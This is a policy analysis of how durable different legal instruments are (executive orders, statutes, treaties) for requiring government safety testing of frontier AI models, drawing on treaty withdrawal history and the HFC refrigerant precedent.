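The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members. By late November 2026 it had at least two, from Bosnia and the EU. Of these two, only Bosnia's counts toward the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the Council's monthly log, lists Bosnia's ratification, and the Council had recorded no ratifications of the convention in November. The convention will take effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification.

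Each party must also make sure its own law carries out the convention. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it already had. A country without such a law may have to pass one, which adds another round of votes.

Governments can make treaties much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months later, and it came into force that October. The duty to warn was simple, and the accident had just shown why other countries needed the information. A treaty requiring governments to warn each other about AI incidents might be adopted and take effect about as quickly after a serious incident, but a treaty limiting AI training would require much more of them.

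### What the Council of Europe convention leaves out

The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it covers frontier AI only loosely. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the same duties, and Ukraine chose to take other measures.

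Its exemptions remove much of what an AI safety treaty would need to cover:

- National defense is outside the convention altogether.
- A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

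A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months with little or no constraint from the convention. The convention does call for risk assessment throughout a system's life, and for testing before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. But each government has wide discretion in carrying out these duties, and the convention has no court or inspectors to enforce them. Parties report to a conference of their representatives within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

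A party can leave the convention by giving notice at any time, without a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so if notice arrived on January 20, the party would be out on May 1. Amending the convention is much harder because every party has to accept the change. A government that wants a duty weakened may therefore find it easier to leave than to renegotiate.

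### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year target

Governments that want faster results can make a political commitment. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

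The Paris Call has some advantages over the convention. Companies can sign it directly, whereas only states and the EU can join the convention. It needs no ratification, so signers can start sharing alerts immediately. It also covers frontier developers, which the convention barely does. But a signer can stop complying without giving notice or breaking any law. On testing, the two differ less in substance than their legal forms suggest, since the binding convention also requires tests only "where appropriate".

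On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to see the effort through.

A year is probably enough for a declaration and might be enough for a framework convention, but it is very short for a detailed treaty. A framework convention sets broad aims first and leaves the specific duties to later agreements called protocols. The best-known example is the UN climate convention, which opened for signature in 1992 and came into force in 1994. Its Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for richer countries, came into force only in 2005. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin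 and Barten, 2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos recommend listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, to avoid a delay like that.

### A treaty that could pause training

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for AI agreements and proposed their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would not ban large training runs in advance, but developers would have to pause if government testers were not convinced that the risk was acceptable. Ideally, the treaty would cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments built them. Scholefield and colleagues consider the United States and China essential members.

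The treaty would work through a network of AI safety institutes like those in Britain and the United States. Each member state would have to:

1. Regulate the training of every model above a compute threshold, which the institutes would set and revise.
2. Give public testers access to the inner workings of these models, such as their weights, at agreed points during training.
3. Make sure that a developer pauses if the institutes find an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.
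4. Have accredited private auditors check each developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
5. Require cloud computing companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses.
6. Accept checks by other members, which could include tracking chip sales, watching data centers from satellites and inspecting sites.

The institutes could also ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay below a set level. Nuclear regulators use numerical limits like this. The US regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

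Letting the institutes revise the threshold avoids a serious weakness of the Council of Europe convention, which can't be amended unless every party accepts the change. The institutes would need to revise it often. Heim and Koessler, two researchers cited in the review, suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. There is also no agreement on the initial threshold, with international proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000.

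Deciding to pause would be the hardest step. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so testers would often have to judge on incomplete evidence. They would also be judging their own country's leading companies. If the American institute cleared a model that Chinese testers thought too dangerous, the US government would decide whether training stopped, because the proposal leaves enforcement to each state. An international body could carry out inspections, which might reduce suspicion, but it could not force a pause.

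Before the United States could join, Congress would probably have to pass a statute giving CAISI, the US testing center, the power to stop training runs and to require companies to take its tests. CAISI has neither power now. Opening military AI projects to foreign inspectors would be harder still. China would have to accept the same inspections. At the time of the review, it had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

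Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may not agree to this until there is evidence of concrete harm. They recommend measures that countries can take sooner, such as incident reporting and customer checks by cloud companies. These would build the tools a treaty needs, and governments could keep the measures even if no treaty followed.

The recommendations do not include a withdrawal clause, so the Vienna Convention's strict default rule would govern withdrawal. But governments would almost certainly negotiate their own terms. Arms control treaties commonly let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice for this. A government that thought it was losing an AI race could easily claim that its supreme interests were at stake.

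### Leaving by notice, expiry and suspension

The table shows how several recent exits worked.

| Treaty | Terms of exit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Skies Treaty | Six months' notice | The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left that November; Russia left in December 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, first US exit | One year's notice, and no notice in the first three years | Trump announced the exit in June 2017; it took effect on November 4, 2020 |
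| Paris Agreement, second US exit | One year's notice | Notice on January 27, 2025; exit a year later |
| New START | Expired after ten years, with one extension of up to five | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023; the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 |
| Landmine ban | Six months' notice, but no exit during a war | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026 |

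The Paris Agreement on climate change did not let any member give notice of withdrawal until it had been in force for three years. Trump therefore had to wait 41 months between announcing the first exit and completing it. By then Joe Biden was about to win the 2020 election. Biden rejoined on taking office, so the United States was out for only 107 days. But Trump had said in June 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, so the long exit period did more for formal durability than for effective durability. The three-year restriction had also expired by 2025, so the second exit took only a year.

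New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also let each side check the other's claims through inspections, which the two countries stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. The treaty had no clause on suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid, then withheld some of its own data in response. International law does allow a state to suspend a treaty when another party has seriously breached it. The treaty formally lasted 15 years, but inspections ended after nine.

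New START expired without the United States or Russia having to decide to end it. They had used the treaty's only extension in 2021 and did not reach the new agreement they needed to keep it going.

Countries may leave a treaty when a dangerous neighbor never joined it. Five countries left the landmine ban after Russia, which is not a party, invaded Ukraine in 2022, because they wanted mines to defend their borders. Their parliaments approved the exits, generally by large majorities, so requiring a legislature's consent would not have kept them in. Ukraine could not complete an exit while it was at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

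AI limits would face similar pressure if a leading AI country stayed outside the treaty. A member might accept the limits while its rival seemed far behind, then want to leave when the rival released a better model. The landmine ban's rule against leaving during a war was meant to bind members when they are most tempted to break the treaty, but Ukraine's suspension suggests that a government under enough pressure will find another way to escape its obligations.

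The length of notice required to leave a treaty matters if the treaty limits AI training. With three months' notice, a government could buy chips and prepare data while still a member, then begin a prohibited training run on the day its exit took effect. Other members would have little time to respond. A year would give them longer to negotiate or prepare, and could outlast a brief panic. If the period is too long, though, a government that feels threatened may secretly break the treaty, which is worse for the other members than an open exit. A year's notice with inspections throughout seems a reasonable compromise.

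### Who can take the United States out

Presidents now leave treaties without a vote in Congress, and since *Goldwater v. Carter* the Supreme Court has not settled whether they may. In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without the full warning. The Justice Department then defended this, arguing in an opinion that Congress cannot require advance notice.

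Congress went further in December 2023. A section of that year's defense authorization act forbids the president to suspend, terminate or leave the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO, without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars spending money on an exit. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and later Trump's secretary of state, sponsored the measure with the Democrat Tim Kaine.

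Congress could put a similar section into a statute that approves or carries out an AI treaty. A president who ignored it would be acting against an express law, so courts would have a stronger reason to intervene than they had in *Goldwater*, where Congress had been silent. But the executive branch would probably argue that the section intrudes on the president's constitutional powers, and someone with standing would have to sue. Foreign governments might also treat the president's notice as valid before American courts ruled on it. The section would make leaving the treaty slower and more embarrassing, and might prevent it.

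Courts elsewhere have occasionally blocked a government from leaving a treaty. In 2017 a South African court ruled the government's notice to leave the International Criminal Court invalid because parliament had not approved it, and the government withdrew the notice.

The form of an agreement also affects how easily the United States can rejoin it after leaving. Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without the Senate, so Biden could rejoin with a signature and a 30-day wait. For an Article II treaty, a new president might have to win two thirds of the Senate again. Some scholars argue that the original consent still counts, but no court has ruled on this. A president can leave either kind of agreement about as easily, but leaving an Article II treaty could be permanent. Supporters of an AI treaty could ask the Senate to state in its original consent that a later president may rejoin.

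### How often agreements end

Withdrawals are a small part of treaty practice, though they get a lot of attention. Helfer counted about 1,500 exits from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or fewer than one exit for every three treaties. Many of these treaties had dozens of members. Some exits were also routine. Under many international labor conventions, for example, a country that joins a revised version automatically leaves the old one.

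These figures are reassuring about treaties in general but are weaker evidence about an AI treaty, because most treaties don't require a government to give up something it badly wants. A treaty limiting frontier AI would resemble an arms control treaty, and the United States has left three major ones since 2002.

Nyarko compared the durability of different forms of US agreement, using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012. An agreement counted as ended when it dropped off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements, as 20 percent did. Article II treaties made up 5 percent of all the agreements, but 94 percent of those on extradition and 1 percent of those on defense.

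An executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50 percent chance of ending by 2012, compared with 15 percent for an Article II treaty. If the annual rate was constant for each type, about 2.3 percent of surviving executive agreements and 0.5 percent of surviving treaties ended each year. At those rates, 79 percent of executive agreements and 95 percent of treaties would last ten years.

These are a model's estimates for a "typical" agreement, a defense agreement with Mexico under President Reagan. An earlier draft of the study also gives a lower pair of figures, 40 and 14 percent. The two pairs are consistent if the higher figures are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk in each period and so are somewhat higher than the actual chance that an agreement ends. In that case the annual rate for executive agreements is closer to 1.7 percent, still far above the rate for treaties, which stays at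 about 0.5 percent.

The gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements also remained after Nyarko allowed for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. Nyarko argues that the gap exists because the Senate's consent is hard to win. If so, the choice of form should matter most when the Senate is hostile. Nyarko's estimates differ slightly in that direction. Treaties had a 73 percent lower risk of ending than executive agreements when Senate support was low, and a 69 percent lower risk when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

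### Does a longer life mean a stronger promise?

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko's study ignores how long governments meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. The United States made four agreements with Taiwan on farm exports between 1957 and 1967, each with new quantities and terms. Under Nyarko's method, every such agreement would look like a failure once it expired, although the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's random sample of international agreements, 76 agreements involved the United States. The executive agreements among them were far more likely than the treaties to have a fixed end date.

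Koremenos adds that a long-lasting agreement can require little change from its members. The United States is still a party to the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but, in Koremenos's view, required little change in American behavior. The coffee agreements that began in 1962 ran for fixed terms, but they required the United States to help enforce export quotas, which went against its free-market principles. Governments renegotiated the quotas several times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983. A permanent agreement might have collapsed over those shares or never been signed.

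Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?* points out that the list *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement ended. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The list also includes "zombie pacts" that nobody uses any more, so being listed does not prove that an agreement still matters.

Swaine also objects to Nyarko's assumption that the president chooses an agreement's form. Senators sometimes insist on a treaty, as they did for the 2002 agreement with Russia on nuclear weapons. If they do so mainly for agreements with large and lasting effects, those agreements might have lasted longer in any form. Most executive agreements, by contrast, rest on authority that Congress gave in advance, and officials can replace them without another vote.

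Despite these objections, US agreements made as Article II treaties do stay on the books longer, and Nyarko's controls make it unlikely that subject matter alone explains the gap. But the study does not show that putting a given agreement through the Senate would make it last longer. Koremenos's objection seems especially damaging, because intended duration could account for much of the difference. The data also end in 2012, before Trump withdrew the US from two Article II treaties, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. I think the 0.5 percent rate is far too optimistic for an AI treaty.

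Koremenos finds that governments tend to choose fixed terms when they cannot predict how an agreement's benefits and drawbacks will change, and few subjects are harder to predict than AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995. A fixed term is risky because relations may be at their worst when renewal comes due, as with New START. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by continuing automatically unless a majority of members voted to end it, with fixed dates for renegotiating the technical terms.

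### Losing a member and losing the treaty

A treaty between two countries ends when one of them leaves. A treaty with many members can survive an exit, at least formally. The landmine ban still has about 160 members, and the Paris Agreement stayed in force both times the United States left. The number of exits is therefore different from the number of treaties that have ended.

How a withdrawal affects a treaty's remaining members depends on which country leaves. Only a few countries have companies that can train frontier models. If a country without such a company left a treaty limiting training, the limit would cover almost as much frontier AI as before. If the United States or China left, the most dangerous models might be outside the treaty, and the other power would have a strong reason to leave too. The treaty could then remain in force among dozens of countries but limit very little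 training.

An AI treaty lasts only as long as its essential members stay committed. Suppose each essential member has a 2 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A treaty that depends on one essential member then has an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years, and one that depends on three has a 55 percent chance. The 2 percent figure is illustrative, and a contested treaty could easily face a higher risk after a change of government.

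Negotiators could require the essential countries to ratify before the treaty binds anyone. This protects each of them from having to limit its companies while a rival stays free, but it also gives each one a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions needs ratification by 44 named countries. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several of those countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Yet North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion in the 25 years after 1998. This suggests that a treaty can support a norm without becoming binding, though restraint may be easier for countries that have already tested their weapons than for companies competing over new models.

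Membership can also bring benefits that a country loses by leaving. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries that meet its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could be quite effective at keeping smaller countries in the treaty. It would be less effective with the United States or China, which have large home markets and could threaten trade restrictions of their own.

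Some treaty duties depend more on full membership than others. If a major power left, the remaining members would still benefit from warning each other about AI incidents and sharing test methods. A limit on training is much more fragile, because each member accepts it largely on condition that its rivals do too. Negotiators could put the training limit in a separate agreement, so that a government could leave it without also leaving the agreement on warnings and test methods.

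## Comparing the instruments for one rule, and combining them

Suppose the United States wants to make frontier developers submit each new model for government testing before release. Politicians have already tried to write this rule as an executive order and as a bill, so it is a good case for comparing the instruments.

### The same rule in four forms

Of the executive orders, Order 14409 comes closest to this rule, but developers can decline the review. The draft that Trump rejected in May 2026 would have made a 90-day review mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Courts might have blocked that version. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that judges would quickly have stopped any permit system that lacked "plausible statutory backing", and Trump cited no particular statute.

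A regulation has the same problem. The power to collect information behind Biden's reporting rule would probably not let officials demand the model itself.

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to take part in a federal safety evaluation before anyone used their advanced models in interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would run the program, and a compute threshold would determine which developers it covered, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Congress has not passed the bill.

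A treaty could require every member state to test its own developers' models, though the United States would probably still need a statute to enforce that duty.

Undoing a regulation takes longer than revoking an order, but it can take less than a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2025) proposed looser rules on refrigerant gases on September 30, 2025, and finalized them about eight months later, on May 21, 2026, according to its fact sheet *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

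| Form of the testing rule | Time to adopt | Who must agree | Who can end it, and how fast | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | About two months for the voluntary version of 2026 | The president, and the companies too unless a statute allows compulsion | Any president, in a day | Agreements with companies, test methods, trained staff |
| Regulation | More than a year; Biden's reporting rule was unfinished after almost 15 months | The agency, under a power from Congress | The agency, in about eight months or more; it can stop enforcing at once | The power to write a new rule |
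| Statute | Often years, plus any delay before the duty starts | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president | The same people; the EU took eight months to delay part of its AI Act | Testing laboratories, and state laws that Congress has not overridden |
| Article II treaty | About five years for the text of the Council of Europe convention, then ratification | Other states, the president and two thirds of the Senate | In practice the president, often on three to twelve months' notice | Any statute that carries out the treaty, and other members' duties |

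Two statutes with the same main requirement can differ greatly in strictness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI had too few testers to meet its deadlines, the rule would do little more than delay releases.

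A statute can also take years to start working after it passes. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and the institute notes that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. A testing law would also need to define terms such as "new model" and "release".

### How many years of testing each form might give

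An order is likely to be adopted and likely to be revoked, while a treaty is the reverse. One way to weigh these against each other is to estimate how many years each form would be in force, on average, over a chosen period:

expected years in force = p × (1 − e^(−h(T−d))) / h

Here p is the chance of adoption, d is the delay in years before the rule starts, h is the annual rate at which the rule ends, and T is the number of years the rule-maker cares about. The formula applies when T is greater than d, and otherwise the answer is zero.

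Once a rule takes effect, its chance of still being in force t years later is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over the remaining T − d years gives the expected life of an adopted rule, and multiplying by p accounts for the chance that the rule is never adopted. Because h is a continuous rate, an h of 0.35 means about a 30 percent chance of ending within a year.

The inputs below are illustrative assumptions. The order's rate of ending is more than ten times the average for executive orders because the other party may campaign against mandatory testing. The statute's rate is about double the rate for agencies that Congress created, and the treaty's is about double the rate derived from Nyarko's study. Two years is a fairly short delay for a statute, since the EU AI Act took more than three years just to become law.

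| Instrument | p | d | h | Years in force over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Statute | 0.3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Statute with better odds | 0.6 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Treaty | 0.1 | 6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Over 20 years, the statute can be in force for at most 18. If Congress passes it, its expected time in force is 11.9 years, because it may end early. Multiplying that by the 30 percent chance of passage gives 3.6 years.

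The order has nearly all its effect in the first five years. The statute overtakes it after about 13 years, or after about six if its chance of passing is 60 percent instead of 30. So someone who expects the most dangerous models to arrive within five years has good reason to want an order now, even one that will probably be revoked. Someone who thinks governments will need to test models for decades should put more effort into a statute.

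The treaty does badly on these inputs because it takes a long time to make and usually isn't adopted. Its durability has little effect. Raising its rate of ending fivefold, to 0.05, would lower the 20-year figure only from 1.3 to 1.0, while doubling its chance of adoption to 20 percent would double the figure to 2.6. Negotiators who want more years of testing would therefore gain more from a text that governments will accept than from stricter exit terms, unless those terms persuade governments to join.

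### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an order the same chance of ending at any time, but contested orders tend to end when the presidency changes party. If a president signs the testing order three months into a four-year term and keeps it, it will be in force for the remaining 3.75 years, whereas a constant rate of 0.35 predicts about 2.1 of those years. If the same president signs it three months before a hostile successor takes office, it will last about three months, but the constant rate still predicts almost three years. The table therefore greatly understates the value of an order signed early in a term and greatly overstates the value of one signed near the end.

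A year under one instrument can also be worth more than a year under another. If developers can decline the tests under the order but a statute makes them compulsory, a year under the order might be worth half as much as a year under the statute. That would halve the order's figures, and the statute would overtake it at about six years instead of 13.

A treaty that included China could require tests of Chinese models, which a US statute cannot reach. This wider coverage could make up for the treaty's poor odds, but over 20 years, each year under the treaty would have to be worth about 2.7 years under the statute. That ratio is plausible if the danger comes equally from the United States and China, but less plausible if American companies stay well ahead.

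The inputs also affect one another. Sponsors can raise a bill's chance of passing by weakening it, and a bill that passes by a narrow margin may be easier to repeal. Anyone using the formula should try several sets of inputs to see whether the ranking changes. With every set of inputs in the table, the executive order ranks first over five years, but the ranking over 20 years depends heavily on the odds in Congress.

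### An order as a bridge to a statute

A government can pursue an order and a statute at the same time. With the first set of inputs, and if what happens to one does not affect the other, at least one would be in force for 2.7 of the first five years and 5.8 of the first 20. The order would provide most of the early coverage and the statute most of the later coverage.

The order can also make the statute easier to write. Officials learn which tests work and how long a review takes, and companies get used to handing over their models. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, one of the bills before Congress, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned in June that the order's review windows and its tier of trusted partners could become something companies are expected to follow.

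By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that this had already happened. After OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8. The center is a liberal advocacy group and a critic of Trump, but the sequence does look like an approval process. The center objects that officials can approve or delay a model under secret criteria, and so could favor one company over another. To restrain officials as well as developers, it wants Congress to pass a statute letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

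An executive order is less useful as a step toward a statute when the procedure it sets up is secret. The White House had still not published its testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Congress can hardly judge whether to make a procedure permanent without knowing what it is. A president who wants a statute to replace the order should publish the procedure, how many models have gone through it and how long each review took.

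Company promises can also serve as a bridge. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies that signed the White House's September accord have now agreed to deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A statute could build on these arrangements by adding a completion date, a duty to publish the findings and a penalty for refusing.

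### Can a stopgap order weaken support for a statute?

Some critics fear that an order makes a statute less likely. Legislators may feel somebody is already dealing with the problem, and companies can point to the order when arguing against a law. The newsletter *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* quotes a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that American labs will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Just Security adds that large companies with good access to the White House may gain more from influencing officials' decisions than from a comprehensive law.

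The formula gives a rough idea of how large this effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of an order. Over 20 years, the statute alone gives 3.6 expected years. Adding an order as strict as the statute increases that total unless it cuts the statute's chance of passing from 30 percent to about 9 percent or less. If the order is voluntary and each year under it counts as half a year, the threshold is about 20 percent. So a strict order is worth having even if it makes the statute much less likely to pass, while a voluntary one does net harm if it reduces the statute's chance by more than a third. Over five years, either order is worth having whatever it does to the statute's chance.

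So far there is little sign that Order 14409 has stopped Congress from trying to pass AI safety legislation. Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a full draft about two weeks later. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. But the November elections probably did more than the order to encourage these bills, and nobody can know what Congress would have done without the order.

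A president worried about this effect could give the order an end date and send Congress a bill the same day. Companies that prefer the order would then have some reason to help pass the bill. The pressure would be modest, because the president could extend the order with a signature, and if it lapsed there might be no testing at all.

### Refrigerant gases and the order of steps

The United States has made policy on refrigerant gases first by regulation, then by statute and then by treaty. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners switched largely to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

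The EPA tried a regulation first, restricting HFCs in 2015 in products such as spray cans and car air conditioners. It relied on a section of the Clean Air Act about substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. On October 15, 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Trump won the presidency a few weeks later and did not send the amendment to the Senate.

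The regulation then failed in court. In *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA* (2017), two of three D.C. Circuit judges held that the old statute did not let the EPA make companies replace HFCs they had already adopted. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA’s Efforts to Ban Hydrofluorocarbons*. Wentz and Biniaz (2017), in *D.C. Circuit Decision on HFC Rule*, pointed out that the ruling raised the question of how the United States could meet its obligations if it joined Kigali. An AI testing rule based on an old statute could fail in the same way, leaving the United States without a domestic rule to carry out a treaty.

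Environmental groups turned to the states for limits on HFCs. NRDC began its campaign in 2018, as it recounts in *The United States Finally Joins a Global Climate Treaty*, and nine states eventually adopted limits. Manufacturers disliked following different rules in different states. They had also developed and patented replacements for HFCs, so they stood to profit from a national phasedown.

Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, led a bill that both environmental groups and industry supported. Congress passed it in December 2020, at the end of Trump's first term, as the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act. It became law as part of a large spending bill (American Chemistry Council, *ACC Calls for Senate Foreign Relations Committee Approval of the Kigali Amendment*). The act requires the EPA to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, in line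 with Kigali (EESI, *Senate Ratification of Kigali Is Good for the Climate and U.S. Competitiveness*).

The treaty came last, on September 21, 2022, when the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two thirds it needed. Mondaq's *US Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) explains that the vote had little direct legal effect inside the United States because the AIM Act already required much the same thing. Approval was probably easier to win because senators were not asking companies to accept new limits, and because joining protected American exporters from the amendment's restrictions on trade with countries outside it. Brookings' *Pivoting from global climate laggard to leader* (2022) reports that the Chamber of Commerce and the main manufacturers' associations urged every senator to vote for the amendment.

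### A statute that outlives the treaty

The AIM Act predates US ratification of the Kigali Amendment and does not depend on it, so a president who withdrew the United States from the amendment would not end the phasedown at home. Congress would have to repeal the act. The treaty also supports the statute, because repealing the act would put the United States in breach of Kigali as long as it remained a party.

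The second Trump administration has already tested part of this arrangement. In 2023 the EPA used a discretionary power in the AIM Act to set dates after which companies could no longer use certain HFCs in new equipment. The final rule of May 2026 postponed or relaxed these limits for supermarkets, cold storage and other users, a change the EPA described as "still meeting statutory requirements". The overall cut in supply continued. Congress had fixed the schedule for that cut in the statute, so the EPA could not loosen it as it had the equipment limits.

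Some affected companies opposed the change. The trade group for refrigerant and equipment distributors warned that it would raise demand for HFCs while the AIM Act was shrinking supply, and would weaken the market certainty companies needed, according to Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*. Other industry groups had petitioned for looser rules. In July 2026 opponents asked a federal appeals court to review the rule (NRDC, *Petition for Review*, 2026).

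Congress could protect AI testing in a similar way, by putting the duty to submit models in a statute that does not mention membership of any treaty. The United States could later join a treaty with the same duty, and a president who left that treaty would not affect testing at home. Sponsors should avoid a clause that applies the duty only "while the treaty is in force", because the president could then end the duty by withdrawing from the treaty.

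A limit on training needs different treatment, because American companies would want to be released from it if China left the treaty. The statute could let Congress suspend the limit by a quick vote in that case, instead of leaving the decision to the president alone.

### Why AI is a harder case than refrigerants

The most important difference is that a manufacturer that gave up HFCs could sell a newer refrigerant instead, often one it had patented. An AI developer whose model fails a safety test has no substitute ready, and may lose customers to a competitor while it fixes the problem. Large developers could still gain from a testing law if it replaced differing state rules or made customers trust their models more, but those benefits are less certain than the profit from a patented chemical.

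Officials can also measure HFCs by weight and check them at the border, though some are smuggled. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure. Two competent testers may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a developer can change the model after the test. Congress can therefore write a schedule for HFCs into a statute more easily than a standard for AI, and an AI law would have to leave more to an agency that a hostile president could control.

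Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the Kigali Amendment, and 137 other countries, including China and India, had joined by the time the Senate voted. American companies that wanted to sell refrigerants abroad would have suffered if the United States had stayed out. There is no comparable AI treaty for the United States to join. The United States and China are the two countries whose membership would matter most, so neither would be joining a system that already worked without it.

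The refrigerant policy also had time to recover from its failures. Almost six years passed between the adoption of the Kigali Amendment and the Senate's vote, including more than three between the court's ruling and the AIM Act. Warming from HFCs builds up gradually, so the delay did limited harm. AI changes much more in six years, so interim rules are more valuable than they were for refrigerants. State laws could provide some of those rules, as they did for HFCs.
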